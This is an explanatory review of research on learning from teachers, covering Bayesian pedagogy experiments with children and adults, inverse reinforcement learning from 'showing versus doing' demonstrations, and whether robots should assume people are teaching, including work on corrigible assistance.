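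Bonawitz and colleagues explain this pattern by what the learner in each lesson already knows. A teacher who leaves something out for one child would probably leave it out for a child who is watching too, but when teaching a parent, she might skip things the parent already knows. Children may also have paid less attention to a lesson taught to a parent, though they learned about the squeaker equally well in both cases. Together, the experiments suggest that by preschool age, eye contact and being addressed are neither necessary nor sufficient for a child to treat something as a complete lesson.

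A follow-up, *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, also gave preschoolers a toy with four functions. Instruction narrowed their exploration only when it came with a demonstration of the target function. The model can accommodate this because, without a demonstration, the teacher hasn't yet chosen which evidence to show and which to leave out.

The same inference applies to values. If someone tells a household robot what she wants, her silence about the bookshelf is some evidence that she doesn't care how the robot arranges it. If the robot only watches her cook dinner, it learns almost nothing from her never touching the bookshelf. Like the Tim who loves squeaking, she had no reason to show anything else. A learner that treated records of ordinary activity as lessons would wrongly conclude that people don't care about most of what they didn't do.

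### Tests with adults and with an algorithm

The 2014 paper tested the equations on three kinds of concept. In the first experiment, students taught the position of a rectangle by marking points inside or outside it. After adjusting for area, 87% of the points they placed inside were in the corners, and 97% of those outside were close to the edge, as the model predicts. Other students saw two points inside a rectangle and had to guess the rectangle. Those who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew a rectangle with the points near its corners, while those who had picked the points themselves did not.

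The second experiment best isolates how people's beliefs about why data were selected affect what they learn from them. Twenty-eight people each chose three lines to teach someone how long the lines in a set tended to be. Nearly half picked a short, a medium and a long one, the combination the model ranks highest. Another 84 people saw three lines, either chosen by these teachers or sampled at random, and the experimenters told them, truthfully or not, which it was. Those who thought a teacher had chosen the lines accepted a narrower range of lengths as belonging to the set, whether or not one had.

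In the third experiment, people taught the causal links among three parts of a system by choosing which parts to switch on. Their choices correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 or higher. Learners matched the predictions less consistently. When a cause unexpectedly failed to work, only people who had already taught in the experiment made the predicted inference. Shafto and colleagues suggest that reasoning about a teacher who is reasoning about a learner is difficult, and that people who have taught can instead remember which examples they used. This finding challenges any account that assumes learners always get the full benefit of being taught.

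A learning algorithm can also benefit from assuming a teacher. *Pedagogical learning* (Ouyang and Frank, 2017) asked online workers to teach four regular expressions, which are patterns programmers use to describe strings of text, such as "exactly five digits" and "ends in s". The workers wrote strings and marked whether each one fit. The 39 workers kept in the analysis gave between one and 13 examples per pattern and mislabelled 6.6% of them. They often showed where a rule's boundary lies by writing a string that fit and then changing it slightly so that it no longer did, such as 12345 followed by 1234.

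Ouyang and Frank then compared two learners on these examples. The plain learner assumed that someone had picked strings at random and labelled them. The teacher-aware learner assumed that someone had chosen the strings to inform the plain learner, while trying to keep them few and short. The teacher-aware learner generally did better. In one comparison, it gave the correct pattern a probability of 0.8, while the plain learner gave it 0.25, less than the one-in-three probability from guessing evenly among the three available patterns.

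There was no gain at α = 1, the value in the 2014 experiments. Ouyang and Frank suggest that their workers may have chosen examples more carefully than that value implies. The comparison was also very small. Each learner considered only three patterns at a time, and the imagined teacher could only choose from sets of examples that real people had written. It shows that the idea can work, but a practical system would have to consider far more patterns and alternative examples a teacher might have written.

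### Teachers who don't know or don't want to help

The equations assume that the teacher knows the truth and wants the learner to know it. If the teacher is ignorant, the learner can infer much less from what the teacher leaves out. Suppose the learner thinks there is an even chance that Tim is pulling parts of the toy at random. After one round of reasoning, the learner is 61% confident that the toy has only one function, instead of 69%.

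People make similar allowances when they judge teachers. In *Not by number alone* (Bass, Hawthorne-Madell et al., 2015), 1,024 adults read cartoons in which a character discovered some or all of a gadget's four functions, then showed some or all of those to a friend. Two functions were useful (telling the time and reporting the weather) and two were not (beeping and saying hello). Participants rated teachers higher if they showed more functions, and lower if they had known more than they showed. When a teacher showed two functions, whether these were the useful ones affected ratings only if the teacher had knowingly left something out.

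Bass and colleagues explain these ratings with a model that inverts the teaching equation to estimate a teacher's α from what the teacher chose to show, given what the teacher knew. With two adjustable parameters, the model accounted for 96% of the variation in average ratings across 15 conditions. A learner could use the same method to work out how much to infer from a particular person's examples, but it would first have to find out what that person knew.

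A teacher may also want to mislead. In *Epistemic trust*, Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012) model a child who hears someone name an object and doesn't know whether the speaker is knowledgeable or helpful. An ignorant informant believes something at random. A helpful informant follows the teaching equation with an exponent of 1, and an unhelpful one follows it with an exponent of −1, choosing words that make the learner less likely to arrive at what the informant believes. The child infers the object's name and the informant's knowledge and intent together.

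Children can judge how far to trust an informant because they already know some of the answers. Someone who calls a ball a shoe must be ignorant or unhelpful, and the child can take that into account when the same person names an unfamiliar object. A machine could do the same with any informant who sometimes talks about things the machine already has good evidence on.

The model reproduces the choices of four-year-olds in several earlier experiments if it assumes that the children start with a moderate expectation that people are knowledgeable and helpful. In one experiment, by Mascaro and Sperber, a puppet warned children that an informant was "a big liar". The informant then pointed to one of two cups as the hiding place of a candy, and four-year-olds tended to choose the other cup. With two cups, a known liar is as useful as an honest person, but if an object has four possible names, a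 lie rules out only one of them.

Versions of the model that considered only knowledge or only intent fit the four-year-olds' choices less well. Later modeling by Eaves covered a much wider range of ages and found that reasoning about intent clearly develops with age, while reasoning about knowledge hardly changes. However, *Developmental shifts in the use of accuracy and calibration* (2026) found that three-year-olds showed only limited signs of tracking how accurate an informant had been, while four-year-olds did track it. Adults also considered whether the informant's confidence matched what the informant knew. So some of the skill of judging an informant's knowledge seems to develop late as well.

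### Teachers who misjudge the learner

A knowledgeable and helpful teacher can still fail by misjudging what the learner might think. In *When teaching breaks down*, adults taught beginners a simple task and were confident that they had taught it well, but the learners didn't understand it. The adults had chosen good examples but overlooked explanations that seem plausible to a beginner, so their examples didn't rule these out. Ouyang and Frank saw something similar when they gave their workers' examples to other people. Some learners understandably concluded from 12345 that the digits in the five-digit pattern had to go up in order.

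A learner that assumes a perfect teacher will misread such examples. It will reason that if the digits didn't have to be in order, the teacher would have included a string like 58432 to show this, but the teacher may never have thought of it. Ouyang and Frank point out that mislabelled examples could also mislead a learner that expects help, because it will look for a reason behind every example, including the mistakes.

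Recent evidence suggests that ordinary teachers also know things about learners that the equations leave out. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 151 adults play master artisans teaching an apprentice which necklaces sell in different villages. Each village liked three short patterns of two or three beads, and the teacher had to convey all three patterns through a single necklace of ten orange or green beads.

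Suppose that a village likes the patterns 000, 11 and 001, where 0 and 1 stand for the two colors. The necklaces 0000000111 and 0001100011 both contain these patterns, but the simpler one, 0000000111, is compatible with 13 wrong sets of patterns, while the other is compatible with 46. The teaching model therefore gives the simpler necklace a higher probability, even though its equations have no term for simplicity. The model predicted people's necklaces better than one that picked a valid necklace at random.

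People's necklaces were even simpler than the model's. To teach 00, 100 and 101, people tended to make 0010010100, in which the three patterns appear one after another from the left. The model rated 1000000101 higher, although the patterns are harder to pick out there. Adding a general preference for simple necklaces did not fully close the gap between the model and people. The teaching model fit best when combined with a preference for laying out the patterns from left to right, which suggests that teachers expected learners to read a necklace like a line of text.

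Ham and colleagues then gave necklaces to 295 learners without telling them who or what had made each one. The learners found only about one pattern in three on average, but they identified the most from the human teachers' necklaces, fewer from the teaching model's, and the fewest from the random ones. The human teachers' advantage suggests that people share expectations about how to read an example, and that a machine using only the standard equations would miss part of what its teachers meant to convey.

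## Showing a task versus doing it

Drawing points or threading beads for a pupil serves only to teach, but most demonstrations also accomplish a practical task. A cook making chicken for dinner washes her hands and moves on. If she is teaching a beginner, she may wash them thoroughly and in plain view, so that the pupil learns to keep raw meat away from other food. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented at a conference in 2016) gives this example and extends the Bayesian model of teaching to cover it.

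### How the model chooses a path

The algorithm takes a list of possible reward functions R and makes three calculations for every path a person might take:

P_doing(path | R) = the product of the probabilities of each step, for a noisily rational person who wants R

P_observing(R | path) ∝ P_doing(path | R) × P(R)

P_showing(path | R) ∝ P_observing(R | path)^α

The third line is the teacher's equation from the Bayesian model, except that a path replaces the examples and the observer assumes the person is just doing the task.

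Suppose a person starts at the bottom middle of a grid three squares wide and two high. Goal X is in the top left corner and goal Y is in the top right. Four two-step paths lead to a goal, and the person sometimes takes the wrong one by mistake. The second and third columns below are made-up probabilities for someone doing the task, and the remaining numbers follow from the formulas.

| Path | Taken when heading for X | Taken when heading for Y | Observer's belief in X | Taken to show X, α = 1 | Taken to show X, α = 10 |
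|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, up (reaches X) | 45% | 1% | 98% | 49% | 83% |
| Up, left (reaches X) | 45% | 9% | 83% | 42% | 17% |
| Up, right (reaches Y) | 9% | 45% | 17% | 8% | 0% |
| Right, up (reaches Y) | 1% | 45% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The top two paths both reach X in two steps, so a person doing the task has no reason to prefer either. But someone heading for Y might well go up first and then reach X by mistake, whereas going left first would already be a mistake. Going left first is therefore better evidence for X, and a person trying to show that X is the goal will favor it. This preference depends on people sometimes making mistakes, because if nobody ever ended up at the wrong goal, every path to X would identify it as the goal with certainty.

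The same reasoning can produce loops. Suppose a person who could stay on white tiles steps onto an orange one with probability 0.5 if orange is safe and 0.1 if it loses them points. After seeing that step, an observer who was 50% sure that orange is safe becomes 83% sure. If the person steps back and does it again, the observer becomes 96% sure, because the model of doing the task treats the second step as an independent choice.

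The formula for showing doesn't penalize longer paths, so Ho and colleagues had to cap the length of the paths they considered. *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018) replaces the formula with a planner that adds the points from the task to a bonus for every increase in the observer's belief in the truth. Under this version, a person keeps looping only while the bonus from another lap is greater than the points it loses.

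### What people do when asked to show

The 2016 paper tested the model in two experiments, with 60 online workers in each. In one, people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal they were told about. For others, the bonus depended on how well a partner who didn't know the goal did after seeing their path. When the goal was up and to the right, for instance, going right first made the person seem to be heading for the lower right corner. For the two goals where the route mattered, people showing the goal to a partner took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for people just doing the task.

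People showing the task were also more likely to swerve, changing direction more than once, on the way to the lower right corner (an average of 0.83 swerving paths, against 0.26 for people just doing it). The model had not predicted this, as it treated the routes to that corner as equivalent. A zigzag is the closest thing to a diagonal on a grid without diagonal moves, and Ho and colleagues suggest that these people were trying to look as if they were heading straight for the corner.

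The other experiment comes closer to teaching values. Reaching a yellow tile ended the round and earned 10 points, and white tiles were worth nothing. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or take away 2 points, which makes eight possible reward functions. All participants knew which colors were safe. Half also knew that another person would learn from watching their path, without seeing their points, and then use that knowledge on a new grid.

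People only doing the task took efficient routes. Those showing it went out of their way to cross several safe colors, stayed on colored tiles when white ones were available, and looped where two safe colors met. They returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others. They earned just as many points, but the loops barely affected their scores because steps on safe tiles carried no penalty.

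Carelessness alone does not explain the detours. The model of doing has a setting for how randomly people act, but even when set to allow more randomness, it fit the showing paths worse than the teaching model did. In the 2018 reanalysis, Ho and colleagues could reject the model of doing for seven of the eight reward functions when people were showing the task, but for only one when they were doing it.

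### How much the observer gains

Ho and colleagues then gave the tile paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that people are only doing the task. The algorithm recovered the true rewards more accurately from showing than from doing. They report the gain only in a chart of the distance between the learned and true rewards, and give no number in the text. They had also barred the algorithm from assigning a positive reward to any tile except the goal. That restriction probably helped, because without it the algorithm might have inferred from the loops that people value standing on orange tiles.

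In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) had new participants watch the 464 recorded paths and judge which colors were safe. The odds of a correct judgment were 1.5 times as high for showing paths as for doing paths. Telling observers that the person was trying to communicate multiplied the odds by only 1.14. For an observer who would otherwise be right 70% of the time, seeing a showing path instead of a doing path would raise accuracy to about 78%, while being told the purpose would raise it to about 73%. In this task, most of the benefit came from the teacher's choice of path, which could help observers who didn't know that anyone was teaching.

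In a further experiment, people lost one point for every step and 10 for every red tile they landed on, so showing could lower their score. Green "jumper" tiles sometimes carried a person two squares instead of one. Strong jumpers did this three quarters of the time and weak ones a quarter. People showing whether their jumpers were strong or weak jumped more often than people simply doing the task, and they took more risks, leaping toward red tiles that they might land on. An observer can infer from a risky leap that the person expects the jumper to be strong, even if the leap fails, but only by considering what the person was attempting. Observers' odds of identifying the jumpers correctly more than doubled when the person was showing, while telling observers about the purpose of the showing made no detectable difference.

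### Artificial teachers and learners

Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, built such a teacher using a simulated robot arm with three colored blocks and 35 possible goals. Suppose the red and green blocks are together and the blue one is apart from them. A naive teacher whose goal is to put blue next to red pushes blue over to red. It does the same when its goal is to bring all three blocks together, so the demonstration is ambiguous. A pedagogic teacher with the first goal instead moves red over to blue, leaving green behind.

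The researchers trained the pedagogic teacher by giving it an extra reward whenever it reached a goal and could then infer, from its own movements alone, which goal it had been pursuing. After training, it could infer the goal from 95.6% of its demonstrations, compared with 83.4% for the naive teacher. In 500 situations chosen for their ambiguity, the naive teacher's demonstrations of two different goals led to the same result 64% of the time, compared with 9% for the pedagogic teacher.

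These figures describe how well the teachers could infer goals from their own demonstrations, and learners were less accurate. A literal learner inferred a goal by considering how it would have acted to pursue each possible one. A "pragmatic" learner did the same but had also been trained to make its own goals recognizable.

| Teacher | Learner | Goals inferred correctly, 100 demonstrations per goal | Goals the learner could reach, 100 demonstrations | Goals inferred correctly, 1,000 demonstrations |
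|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Literal | 30.9% | 50.2% | 75.3% |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 49.6% | 62.7% | 80.0% |
| Naive | Pragmatic | 61.3% | 84.8% | 76.0% |
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 69.2% | 89.4% | 84.7% |

The pedagogic teacher improved a literal learner's results by 19 percentage points when demonstrations were scarce, but by only 5 when there were ten times as many. The pragmatic learner did well with few demonstrations even without a pedagogic teacher, because its own behavior differed more between goals and gave it a clearer basis for comparison.

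The setup made the task easier for both robots. They had the same bodies and the same list of goals, so if the teacher could interpret a demonstration, the learner probably could too. The teacher also told the learner whether each guess was right. Neither robot had a model of the other, and Caselles-Dupré and colleagues left detecting a pedagogic teacher to future work.

### Why a shared payoff rewards teaching

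The people in Ho's experiments taught because their bonuses depended on it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues build the same incentive into a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same payoff, set by the person's reward function, which only she knows. The robot starts with a prior over possible reward functions and watches what the person does. She has a reason to teach, though the rules don't mention teaching, because a robot that understands her will earn more for both of them. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) traces the word "cooperative" in the game's name to this incentive.

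An example with office supplies shows the size of the incentive. A person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She first makes two items in any combination, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly better. If only her own turn counted, she should make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples will infer that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it will infer that she values them about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

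The same arithmetic shows when teaching stops being worthwhile. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92 × (1 − θ), and one of each followed by 50 of each are worth 51. So she should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person does what is best for the task, as if no robot were there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that behaving this way is not always the person's best response, even to a robot that assumes it. They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that break the assumption.

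They also simulated both kinds of demonstration on a grid with several rewarding areas. An expert demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. An instructive one also visited the other good area. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, robots that learned from instructive demonstrations earned significantly more reward than those that learned from expert ones. The robots did best when they modeled the person as moderately noisy. A robot that models the person as acting randomly learns nothing from a path, while one that models the person as perfect can't distinguish between the many reward functions that share the same best path.

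The simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned, which no ordinary user does. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that people may find it easier to do a task well than to teach it optimally, since teaching also requires them to think about how the robot learns. The best strategies in the game also assume that the person and the robot have agreed in advance on how to act and how to interpret each other. The person has an incentive to teach only if they know that a machine is watching and care about what it will do later. If the robot were never going to make anything, the person who slightly prefers staples would make two staples.

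### Recognizing teaching from the path alone

Loops and detours may reveal that someone is teaching even when nobody says so. Ho and colleagues tested this with a model observer that was given neither the reward function nor whether the person was trying to inform anyone. It assigned a higher probability of teaching to the paths of people who were showing the task than to those of people who were only doing it. The estimated difference was small, at 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the colored tiles and 0.17 for the jumpers.

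People look for similar signs. In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) showed participants a dot that represented a person walking and asked whether the person was trying to communicate with someone watching from above. Paths seemed more communicative the further they strayed from the shortest route (a correlation of 0.80), and also when they repeated a movement. The ratings depended on whether a practical aim could explain the path. When the researchers added walls that explained the odd routes, the average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99 out of 7.

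But inefficiency alone isn't enough. Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating through Acting*, filmed an actress making 30 everyday movements, such as drinking from a mug. Viewers rated a movement as most communicative when the mug stood untouched on the table (5.29 out of 7). Ratings were lower when she was holding the mug (4.23) and lowest when there was no mug (3.87). Without the mug, viewers correctly identified the action only 42% of the time. A movement seems most communicative when people can tell what it would normally achieve and see that it isn't achieving it.

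A learner can easily mistake such a movement for clumsiness. People also double back because they are lost, have made an error, are running a second errand or are avoiding something the camera missed. If one recorded path in ten is a demonstration, and half of demonstrations contain a loop compared with 5% of other paths, then seeing a loop raises the probability that the path is a demonstration from 10% to 53%. If the other paths come from beginners, who loop 20% of the time, the probability rises only to 22%. When Royka and colleagues described a setting where communication was unlikely, participants easily thought of practical reasons for even the strangest paths.

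The learner may also infer that the person likes looping. Adults tend to explain an inefficient movement by assuming the movement itself is the goal, according to research cited in *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors*. A reward learner can make the same mistake by assigning a positive value to orange tiles, and a robot trained on that value might move in circles.

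The details of a path can help separate these explanations. A clumsy person should stumble onto unsafe tiles as well as safe ones, whereas a teacher loops where the tiles are safe. A fixed liking for orange does not easily explain why someone makes two laps and then leaves, because the tile is worth as much on the third lap as on the first. A teacher has a reason to stop, since the observer has probably understood by then. But someone who likes orange might also leave out of boredom, and a learner could use the first test only if it already knew which tiles were safe.

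People can also teach without making loops. Royka, Török and Jara-Ettinger (2023), in *Guiding Inference*, asked people to collect a particular fruit on a grid while making their target obvious to an observer. Only 5.62% of paths were longer than necessary, and the extra steps looked like mistakes. People signaled their target by choosing, among equally short routes, the one that ruled out the other fruits soonest. A learner that assumed nobody was teaching when a path was efficient would therefore have misread nearly all of the signaling. The colored-tile task had called for detours because the shortest path often missed some of the safe colors.

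Another group of participants could partly tell which of these efficient paths were signals. Their ratings correlated at 0.65 with how often people had used each path to signal. But these participants knew that some players were signaling, and Royka and colleagues leave open whether anyone would notice unprompted. They suggest that the pattern might become clear if the same person acted transparently in many situations. If people who are signaling choose the clearer of two equally short routes 90% of the time and everyone else chooses it half the time, a single clear route raises the probability that someone is signaling from 10% to only 17%. Five in a row from the same person would raise it to 68%.

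## When the learner misjudges the teacher

A learner that can't tell whether someone is teaching will sometimes guess wrong. Milli and Dragan asked which wrong guess does more harm. They call a person literal if she only pursues her goal, and pedagogic if she also tries to reveal it. A literal learner assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic learner assumes she is pedagogic.

### Grass and pavement

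In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and tries to infer whether walking on the grass is acceptable. It knows that walking on the pavement is acceptable. There are two equally good routes, one across the grass and one along the pavement. If grass is fine, a literal person takes each route half the time, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show this. If grass is off limits, both keep to the pavement.

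Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 1/2 to grass being fine and then sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot lowers that probability to 1/3, because someone who was free to use the grass would still take the pavement half the time. A pedagogic robot lowers it to zero, because it expects her to have used the grass if she could. A pedagogic robot therefore infers too much from a literal person, who may have picked the pavement at random, while a literal robot infers too little from a pedagogic person, who would take the pavement only if grass were not fine.

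One way to compare these errors is to square the gap between the robot's belief and the truth, then average over everything the person might do:

| Person | Robot | Belief that grass is fine, after seeing pavement | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 1/3 | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 1/3 | 0.17 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0 | 0.25 |

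The pedagogic robot's mistake is also hard to undo. If a literal person takes the pavement on Monday and the grass on Tuesday, her behavior is impossible under the robot's model, whether or not grass is fine. The robot then can't use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs unless its model allows for slips.

### The ranking and its proof

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings always come in this order. Let H₀ and H₁ be the literal and pedagogic person, R₀ and R₁ the literal and pedagogic robot, and U the payoff that person and robot share:

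U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof has one step for each inequality:

1. R₁ is the best response to a pedagogic person, so she does at least as well with R₁ as with R₀.
2. A pedagogic person chooses her behavior to help a literal robot, so R₀ does at least as well with her as with a literal person.
3. R₀ is the best response to a literal person, so she does at least as well with R₀ as with R₁.

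It follows that a robot does at least as well when it mistakes a teacher for a non-teacher as when it mistakes a non-teacher for a teacher. But these two cases differ in the person as well as the robot, and a designer can choose only the robot. The ranking does guarantee that the literal robot's worst case is no worse than the pedagogic robot's, because both robots do worst with literal people and the literal robot does at least as well with them. Which robot does better on average depends on how many people teach. In the grass example, the pedagogic robot has the lower average error only if more than 60% of people are pedagogic.

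The proof makes three assumptions. The person and the robot must have the same goal, which rules out anyone trying to sell something or mislead. The robot must respond optimally to its model of the person. And a literal robot must do at least as well when the person teaches as when she behaves ordinarily, though she can be irrational in any other way.

The last assumption can fail if a literal robot sees a teacher loop around on orange tiles and wrongly concludes that she likes orange. If the robot would have learned more from her ordinary route, the second inequality no longer holds, and the literal robot may not be the safer choice for people who teach.

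### A test on people who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the paths across colored tiles that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people. Some of these people were just doing the task, and others were showing it to a learner. Each robot started with equal probability on the eight possible reward functions, updated those probabilities from the paths, and selected the most probable function. The pedagogic robot was built on the assumption that people follow the planning version of the teaching model, in which they weigh earning points against teaching. Its settings were the ones that had best matched people's paths.

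The worst pairing was the pedagogic robot with people who were just doing the task, as the theory predicts. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant. When Milli and Dragan replaced the real people with simulated ones who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one, as expected. The pedagogic robot's poorer results with real teachers therefore came from some difference between those teachers and the model.

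People who are asked to teach don't always do it. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of people just doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of people asked to teach. Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% of people taught and the rest just did the task. The pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

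In a second model, each person switches between teaching and doing from one step to the next, and an even split best fit the teaching group as a whole. The best split for individuals varied widely, and many were close to all teaching or all doing. The pedagogic robot scored 97% when every simulated person had the even split and 90% when each had the split estimated for a real participant, so the group average understated the difficulty. Mixing in even 1% of the other pure model improved the fit greatly, probably because each pure model gives almost no probability to some moves that people make.

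Mixed purposes explain only part of the result, because a pedagogic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to unknown ways people depart from the model. One such departure may be a habit like the left-to-right layout of the teaching necklaces, which the standard equations don't predict.

The result comes from small grids and a single cognitive model of teaching. The eight reward functions may also have favored the literal robot. None of them made a colored tile desirable, so the robot could not wrongly infer from a teacher's loops that a tile was desirable. The participants were teaching another person, and they may teach a robot differently.

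### Why a better prediction can give a worse inference

Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people can reduce its error, but does not always do so. In the grass example, if 60% of people teach, both robots have an average error of 0.10, and a robot that uses the 60% figure has an average error of 0.08. But when Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot the step-by-step mixture, which predicted the real teachers' paths much better, it inferred their rewards no better than before.

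They explain that predicting behavior and inferring values are different tasks. A model's *predictive likelihood* is the probability it gives to the observed behavior when the person's values are known. Its *inferential likelihood* is the probability it gives to the true values after applying Bayes' rule to the behavior. They give an example with two possible values, A and B, three possible acts, and nine observations:

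| Act | Times seen when A is true | Times seen when B is true | Model 1: probability under A, B | Model 2: probability under A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 | 2/3, 0 | 2/3, 0 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| Third | 0 | 4 | 0, 2/3 | 0, 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly, and its predictive likelihood is four times that of Model 2. For inference, only the second act matters, because the other two identify the value with certainty under both models. Starting from equal belief in A and B, Model 1 gives each a probability of 1/2 after the second act, so its inferential likelihood over the three cases is (1/2)³ = 1/8. Model 2 gives A a probability of 1/3 and B 2/3, so its inferential likelihood is (1/3) × (2/3)² = 4/27, which is higher. The paper prints the last exponent as 3 instead of 2. This appears to be a slip, since an exponent of 3 would give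 8/81, which is less than 1/8 and would reverse the conclusion.

The result in this example depends on the prior. B is twice as common as A in the data, but the calculation treats them as equally likely, and Model 2's mistake about behavior happens to compensate for that error. With the correct prior, Model 1 would fit the data better, by 4/27 to 16/125.

Even when the prior is right, the model that predicts behavior better can be worse at identifying the goal, as long as both models are imperfect. Suppose that two goals are equally common and that walkers pause on 90% of trips whatever their goal. They turn left on 80% of trips toward the first goal and 20% of trips toward the second. One model has the correct probability for pauses but puts every turn at 50%, while another has the correct probabilities for turns but puts every pause at 50%. The first model gives a typical trip a higher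 probability (36% against 30%, as a geometric mean), but it can't be used to tell the goals apart, whereas the second identifies the goal 80% of the time. A richer model of teaching may likewise gain most of its accuracy from details unrelated to what the person wants.

### Learning values directly from behavior

Milli and Dragan suggest fitting models for inference instead of prediction, but note that the mathematics is harder. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) avoid modeling the person, so they don't have to specify whether anyone was teaching. They collect behavior from tasks with known rewards, then train a neural network to infer the reward directly from the behavior. They prove that, with enough data and under some technical conditions, the network's inferences become as good as the behavior allows.

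In one test, a simulated robot arm reached toward where an object should go without picking up the object. Robots trained on the rewards inferred from these gestures closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for robots trained on the true rewards. Standard imitation methods made no progress because they treated the gesture as the task.

The guarantee holds only if people behave the same way during training and use. A network that has learned from people going about their work may misread the same people once they start to teach. The method also needs many tasks with known rewards, and the demonstrators in these experiments were simulated. When an arm circled the wrong spot during a pick-and-place task, the score fell from 78% with 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states for each to 2% with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states for each.

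An earlier comparison by Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also shows that this approach needs a lot of data. They trained a separate network to identify the goal of a pedagogic demonstration. With 100 demonstrations per goal, it was right only 46% of the time, far less often than their pragmatic learner. With 1,000, it was right 82% of the time, nearly as often as the pragmatic learner.

### A literal robot that nobody can correct

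Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply to Milli and Dragan that a literal robot can leave people with no way to get what they want. In their example, a person and then a robot each add one last block to a tower of two to finish a shape. One possible shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top.

Someone who wants the first shape has to place her block at the side, while someone who wants the second can start with either position. To a literal robot, a side placement is therefore only twice as probable under the first shape as under the second. If the robot began with a 30% belief in the first shape, a side placement raises that to 46%, however rational it assumes the person to be. It still thinks the second shape is more likely, so it puts its own block on top and completes that one. If the person had put her block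 on top, the robot would have added one at the side and completed the same shape, so she can't get the first shape with either move.

A pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have put her block on top, since that leaves no doubt. So it reads a side placement as a request for the first shape and places its own block there too. Starting on top has no downside for a person who wants the second shape, because that shape comes out the same in either order. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result whenever it links each goal to its own signal and none of the signals has a downside.

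Lazarski and Fisac argue that a pedagogic robot gives people more control even when its model of them is wrong. Their example supports this on average, though literal people do worse. With a 30% chance of the first shape, the literal robot builds the right shape 70% of the time for everyone. The pedagogic robot is right 100% of the time with pedagogic people but 65% of the time with literal people, because they start the second shape with a side placement half the time. These numbers satisfy Milli and Dragan's ranking, but the pedagogic robot is still better on average if more than one person in seven is pedagogic. Lazarski and Fisac calculated their results without testing any users, so we don't know whether people would discover the signal.

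Milli and Dragan instead favor helping people teach, perhaps by building simpler robots that people can understand more easily. Simulations by Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, give this some support. Their learners had to work out which picture a speaker was describing. Some speakers expected a literal listener and spoke more explicitly, while others expected the listener to infer what they left unsaid. Literal learners reached 80.7% accuracy after learning from explicit speakers and 79.1% after learning from the others. Learners that reasoned about the speaker reached 84.8% and 83.2%. Explicit teaching helped both kinds of learner, but so did reasoning about the speaker. However, all the speakers chose their words to inform, so the simulations don't cover a learner that mistakes ordinary activity for a lesson.

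### Estimating how a particular person teaches

A learner can make different assumptions about different people. In *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022), an artificial tutor picks colored balls, most of which are purple. If five demonstrations in a row are less probable than average, the learner concludes that the tutor is avoiding purple on purpose and that purple doesn't matter for the goal. This rule will sometimes mistake ordinary demonstrations for deliberate ones. If half of ordinary demonstrations fell below the average, a run of five would occur by chance after about 62 demonstrations.

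A robot can also judge how well a person has taught each part of a task. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) estimates from the teaching data which features the person taught reliably. It then asks the person to choose between pairs of possible movements, picking the questions that will be most informative about the remaining features. For example, if someone crosses orange tiles carefully but never goes near a cyan one, the robot can ask about cyan tiles and doesn't need to know whether the person avoided them deliberately.

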